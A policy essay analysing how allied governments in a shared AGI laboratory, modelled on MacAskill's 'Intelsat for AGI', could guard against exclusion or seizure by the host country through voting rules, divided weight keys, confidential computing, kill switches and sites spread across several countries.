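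If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a laboratory with a third of the leaders' computing power would reach their present level in about a year, and one with a tenth would take two years. A breakthrough that the leaders missed could shorten the wait, but governments cannot plan when one will happen.

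A model a year or two behind the frontier would be good enough for many purposes, such as running public services or helping doctors with paperwork, but free models may already be good enough for these too. Open models were only months behind closed ones in late 2025, and the gap is still modest. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi said its open model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). These scores don't convert neatly into months, but if a shared laboratory finished a 2025-scale model in 2029, a better one could easily be available for anyone to download.

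The laboratory would therefore need a goal that open models can't meet. Making models reliable enough for power grids or hospitals is a good candidate, because much of that research can begin with models that others have trained. Another is preparing for the possibility that developers stop releasing new open models. Members could keep copies of the best current ones and employ a team able to improve them, which would cost far less than trying to reach the frontier.

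To protect against the newest cyberattacks, defenders need a model about as capable as the attackers'. A laboratory two years behind the frontier would not have replaced Mythos when Europe lost access to it in June 2026. Abecassis and colleagues say that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce the members' vulnerability, though a partnership that fell short would still train people and produce useful data. With the sums committed so far, governments can expect only the training and data. To reduce their vulnerability, they would have to spend tens of billions of euros, put most of the chips in one place and keep paying as costs rose.

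## Whether members can hold the host country to its promises

Even if a laboratory kept its secrets and reached the frontier, the host country could still take it from the other members. The host country issues the visas and controls the electricity supply, and its police can enter the building even if the treaty forbids it. It could send the other members' staff home and close their accounts, excluding them as the US Congress excluded Britain when it ended wartime nuclear cooperation. It could also seize the computers and continue developing the model alone.

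William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", a proposal for Forethought, contains the most detailed protections against both dangers. The allies would get votes, and half of the computers would be outside the United States. The founders would divide the key to the model weights among themselves, and their leaders would all have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

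Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries "in good standing", which have accepted the project's limit on training. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the last 23% in stages, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

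If holders of all the equity vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision. The nine founders together have 67%, which is just enough. If the other eight founders split their 15% equally and one of them refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

The result changes if companies buy the shares on sale and those shares drop out of the count. The United States would then hold 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%, and would need nobody else's votes.

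| Equity that counts in the vote | US share of the votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except 22 points held by companies | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| All except the 23 points for later buyers | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States could also have 67.5% of the vote on the first day, before anyone has bought the extra shares. It would have 77.6% if the countries in good standing had no vote either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that countries outside the project would not vote.

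Neither the treaty nor MacAskill's footnotes make clear whether non-voting equity is excluded from the count. The draft in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of his proposal, also omits the requirement for the founders' consent. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, which include amending the treaty. On the reading least favourable to the allies, the United States could therefore rewrite the whole agreement by itself. This is probably an oversight, but the allies' lawyers would need to correct it.

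With the founders' consent restored, the allies are in a much better position. Major decisions would need the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five partners. The Five Eyes countries would be one short. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block any major decision if they voted together. Small founders gain the most from this rule. If the eight allies divided their equity by national income, New Zealand would own about 0.2% of the project. That is too little for a seat on the board, which requires 1%, but its consent would count as much as Japan's.

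The original Intelsat used a simpler rule. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some decisions, the additional 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. The rule counted allied votes separately, so the United States could not have met it by increasing its own share. An AI treaty could likewise require a fixed percentage of votes from members other than the host.

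No voting rule would cover everything the host might do. American immigration officials could send foreign staff home without asking the project's board. The draft also makes enforcement of the agreement a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the vote. The United States holds 52%, so the other members could never reach two-thirds without it. A country accused of breaking the treaty should lose its vote on that question, but the draft has no such clause.

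The timing also favours the host. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty is temporary, and members must replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The allies might therefore negotiate the permanent terms when the United States already had the technology and needed its allies much less.

### Dividing the key

Forethought's plan would encrypt the model weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. MacAskill suggests a method called secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing.

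Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 5. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 5 + 4*x*. It gives each country one share, which is the line's height at *x* = 1, 2 or 3 (9, 13 or 17), and deletes everything else. The countries holding 9 and 17 can see that the line rises by 8 in two steps, or 4 in each, so its height at *x* = 0 must be 9 − 4 = 5. A country that has only the 9 knows one point, and a line through one point can have any slope. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that someone with too few shares can't rule out any possible secret.

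For a six-of-nine rule, the computer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients, so it takes six points to fix the curve. The secret would be the short key that unlocks the weights, so each founder could keep its share in a safe while encrypted copies of the model sat in several countries. The founders would have to create the key together or watch the machine that creates it, because that machine would briefly hold the whole key.

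Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of those groups don't include the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock a stored copy of the model in Europe or Asia after a break with Washington, which protects them well against exclusion. American negotiators might see this as giving the model to foreign governments, and could insist that the US share always be one of the six. That would give the United States a veto and remove the allies' protection.

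Divided keys protect a model's weights only while the weights are encrypted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for protecting the weights, but chips normally can't run a model on encrypted weights, so they must be decrypted for use. If six founders approved a month of testing at an American site, whoever ran the machines might copy the weights during that month. The allies couldn't undo this by withholding their key shares later. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights change at every step and stay in the machines' memory for months.

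### Protecting weights in use

Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The weights stay encrypted in memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a sealed-off part of the processor. The chip also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running there. The founders could release the decryption key only to a machine running the program they had approved. An American technician with access to the whole building would then see only encrypted data.

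*Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already include confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to use it for running finished models. Using it for training is still mostly a research project.

Confidential computing also wasn't designed to withstand a long attack by the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one could expose the weights. A host government would have the machines in its own territory and as much time as it wanted to attack them. The chip manufacturer also usually manages the keys. The main manufacturers are American, so the allies would be relying on companies that must obey American law.

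A proposed device called a secure weight module would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system and no command for copying the weights out. Leading firms estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop protection for such a case against state attackers, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even with the module, someone could train an imitation on the model's answers.

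Researchers are also looking for ways to run a model without assembling its weights in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "shared model governance" to mean that a model can run only if every party agrees, and treats the methods for this as unsolved problems. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), each server holds a few layers of the model, and as long as one server stays honest, the others cannot rebuild it. *SSNet* (2024) keeps the weights divided into secret shares even during the calculation.

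*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. Each participant handles only part of the model, and pieces collected at different times don't fit together. But the method assumes that no participant or group of attackers can supply more than a small part of the computing power. MacAskill would put half of that power in the United States, so the method would fail against the member he most wants to restrain.

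### Switches that stop the computers

The kill switches are there in case the United States takes over the data centres after building AGI. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to them. *Taking control* (2023), a plan for the Multinational AGI Consortium, would instead have the central institution maintain the switch. That would be less useful against the host country, whose police could arrest the people in charge of the switch.

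Giving the switch to nine governments also creates a risk of unjustified shutdowns. If each government had a 1% chance a year of using it by mistake or losing control of it to a hacker, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 9% a year. Requiring any two governments to act together would cut this to about 0.3%, if the mistakes were independent. But the host could then more easily stop a justified shutdown by pressuring the governments most likely to join it.

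The switch also has to work in a building that the host controls. Engineers could probably bypass a switch that only cut the power. An operating licence would be harder to bypass, because each chip would stop unless it regularly received a new signed permission. Members could then shut the chips down by no longer signing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a version that lets each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect governments to use it mainly as a threat, to make a leading state slow down or share its technology.

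*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding a processor to each AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to check how people use the chip. The enclosure could permanently disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Changes to the rules would need signatures from all or most of the participating states, so the host couldn't remove the restrictions by updating its chips on its own.

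The members would still have to trust whoever made the chips. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. As one solution, they propose that rival blocs each design a security processor for the same chip, which would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 it made, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip.

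The last column of this table is a judgement about which safeguards could protect a frontier model today.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Key divided among the founders | The host unlocking a stored model alone | Yes, because the key is small however large the model is |
| Confidential computing | Technicians reading the weights of a running model | Partly, but not against a determined host government |
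| Model split between countries | Any one country assembling the weights | No, and half the computing power would be in one country |
| Secure weight module | Anyone removing the weights from the device | No, it is probably several years away |
| Switch that cuts the power | The host using the computers after a shutdown | Yes, but the host could probably bypass it |
| Operating licences in tamper-proof chips | The host using seized chips for long | No, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists several unsolved technical problems |

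### Computers in several countries

Until the technical safeguards improve, the location of the computers will probably matter more. MacAskill would put half of them in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand. The draft treaty would allow a single allied country to host the other half, and that country could then exclude the rest of the members as well.

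If the United States excluded its allies, they would still have half of the project's chips. With an encrypted copy of the model and six shares of the key, they could keep using it. Distributed sites therefore protect the allies well against exclusion. They do much less to prevent seizure, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and Washington could replace the allies' half with chips from American companies' data centres.

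This protection would also slow training and give the allies more sites to guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping the weights at a few locations, since inspectors must know about every copy to monitor a model's use. Belfield sees benefits in running a finished model in several participating states, including faster responses for users. A reasonable compromise would be to train at one main site and keep an encrypted copy of the model, with enough chips to run it, in each of at least two other countries.

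### Foreign operators, chips and courts

Foreign staff could also be a check on the host if they helped to run the machines. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping a representative of each major bloc on site at the factories that make the protected chips. Members could do the same at a data centre. If Europe, East Asia and the other English-speaking allies each wanted one engineer in the control room day and night, they would need about five people for each post, or 15 in total.

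An engineer in that room could refuse to approve a suspicious transfer of weights and warn her government within minutes. She couldn't stop the police from removing her, and her visa would depend on the host, as foreign researchers at NIST learned in 2026. A host-state agreement like CERN's could make her harder to expel. Even if the agreement failed, the sudden removal of every foreign operator would be a clear signal for the allies to withhold their key shares and stop signing licences.

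The allies' control over chip production gives them more power, at least for now. The United States did not need allied technology to build satellites, but Forethought points out that the country depends on TSMC in Taiwan for advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for chipmaking machines. If the Dutch government stopped exports, the United States would struggle to expand its data centres. But its existing chips would keep working for years, and it could retaliate by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines.

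This leverage could disappear once the United States has its own chip industry or enough chips to build AGI, which is when its allies would most need that leverage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could divide the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. The United States has instead spent heavily on moving chip production back to its own territory.

MacAskill's draft has no arbitration clause. The United Nations' agreement with the United States about its New York headquarters has one, and the two sides disagreed over it in 1988, after Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration, but the United States refused. An American judge then kept the mission open by ruling that the new law didn't override the headquarters agreement.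 Later that year, the State Department denied the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, a visa to address the General Assembly, so the Assembly met in Geneva to hear him.

The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States had some force in an American court, but when the US refused Arafat a visa in 1988, the UN could hear him in person only because it had another building abroad. An AI project would also need a site outside the host country. A tribunal might award the other members compensation for their investment, but the case could take years, and the host would still know how to build the model.

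*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes wide international ownership of AI companies, with measures to reduce the risk that a government expropriates them. It presents this as more practical than an Intelsat model. A host country that seized such a company would hurt domestic as well as foreign investors, which might make it hesitate. Foreign shareholders would still have a stronger claim to the company's profits than to its models.

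### What a host would accept

MacAskill thinks his overall terms are not very demanding, because the United States would still control most decisions. He is less confident about the kill switches, writing in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." American security officials would have a strong objection, since eight foreign governments could stop a system that the US economy or armed forces might depend on. A hostile state could also try to break into any of the eight.

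The footnote describes a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would find this easier to accept, but the allies would gain much less from it, because the United States could keep running its own chips even if the allies destroyed theirs.

For the allies, a promise that only the United States can enforce is a poor return on billions of dollars. They could cite the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. They would probably insist on keeping some computers and a usable copy of the model outside the United States, and might give up the kill switches in exchange.

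Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to consider when a state would keep such a bargain. Suppose a government gives the present balance of power a value of 1, winning the AI race a value of 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe a value of zero. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if that risk is above about 11%, close to the 10% that they estimate.

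A host with much weaker allies would be harder to restrain. If it had a 90% chance of winning without them, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 26% for the same government to keep its word. The allies can't do much about how highly the host values winning, but they can reduce its chance of winning alone by keeping enough chips, experienced staff and a copy of the model to continue without the host. They would need to agree on those terms before paying for the first data centre, while the host still wants their money and chipmaking machines.
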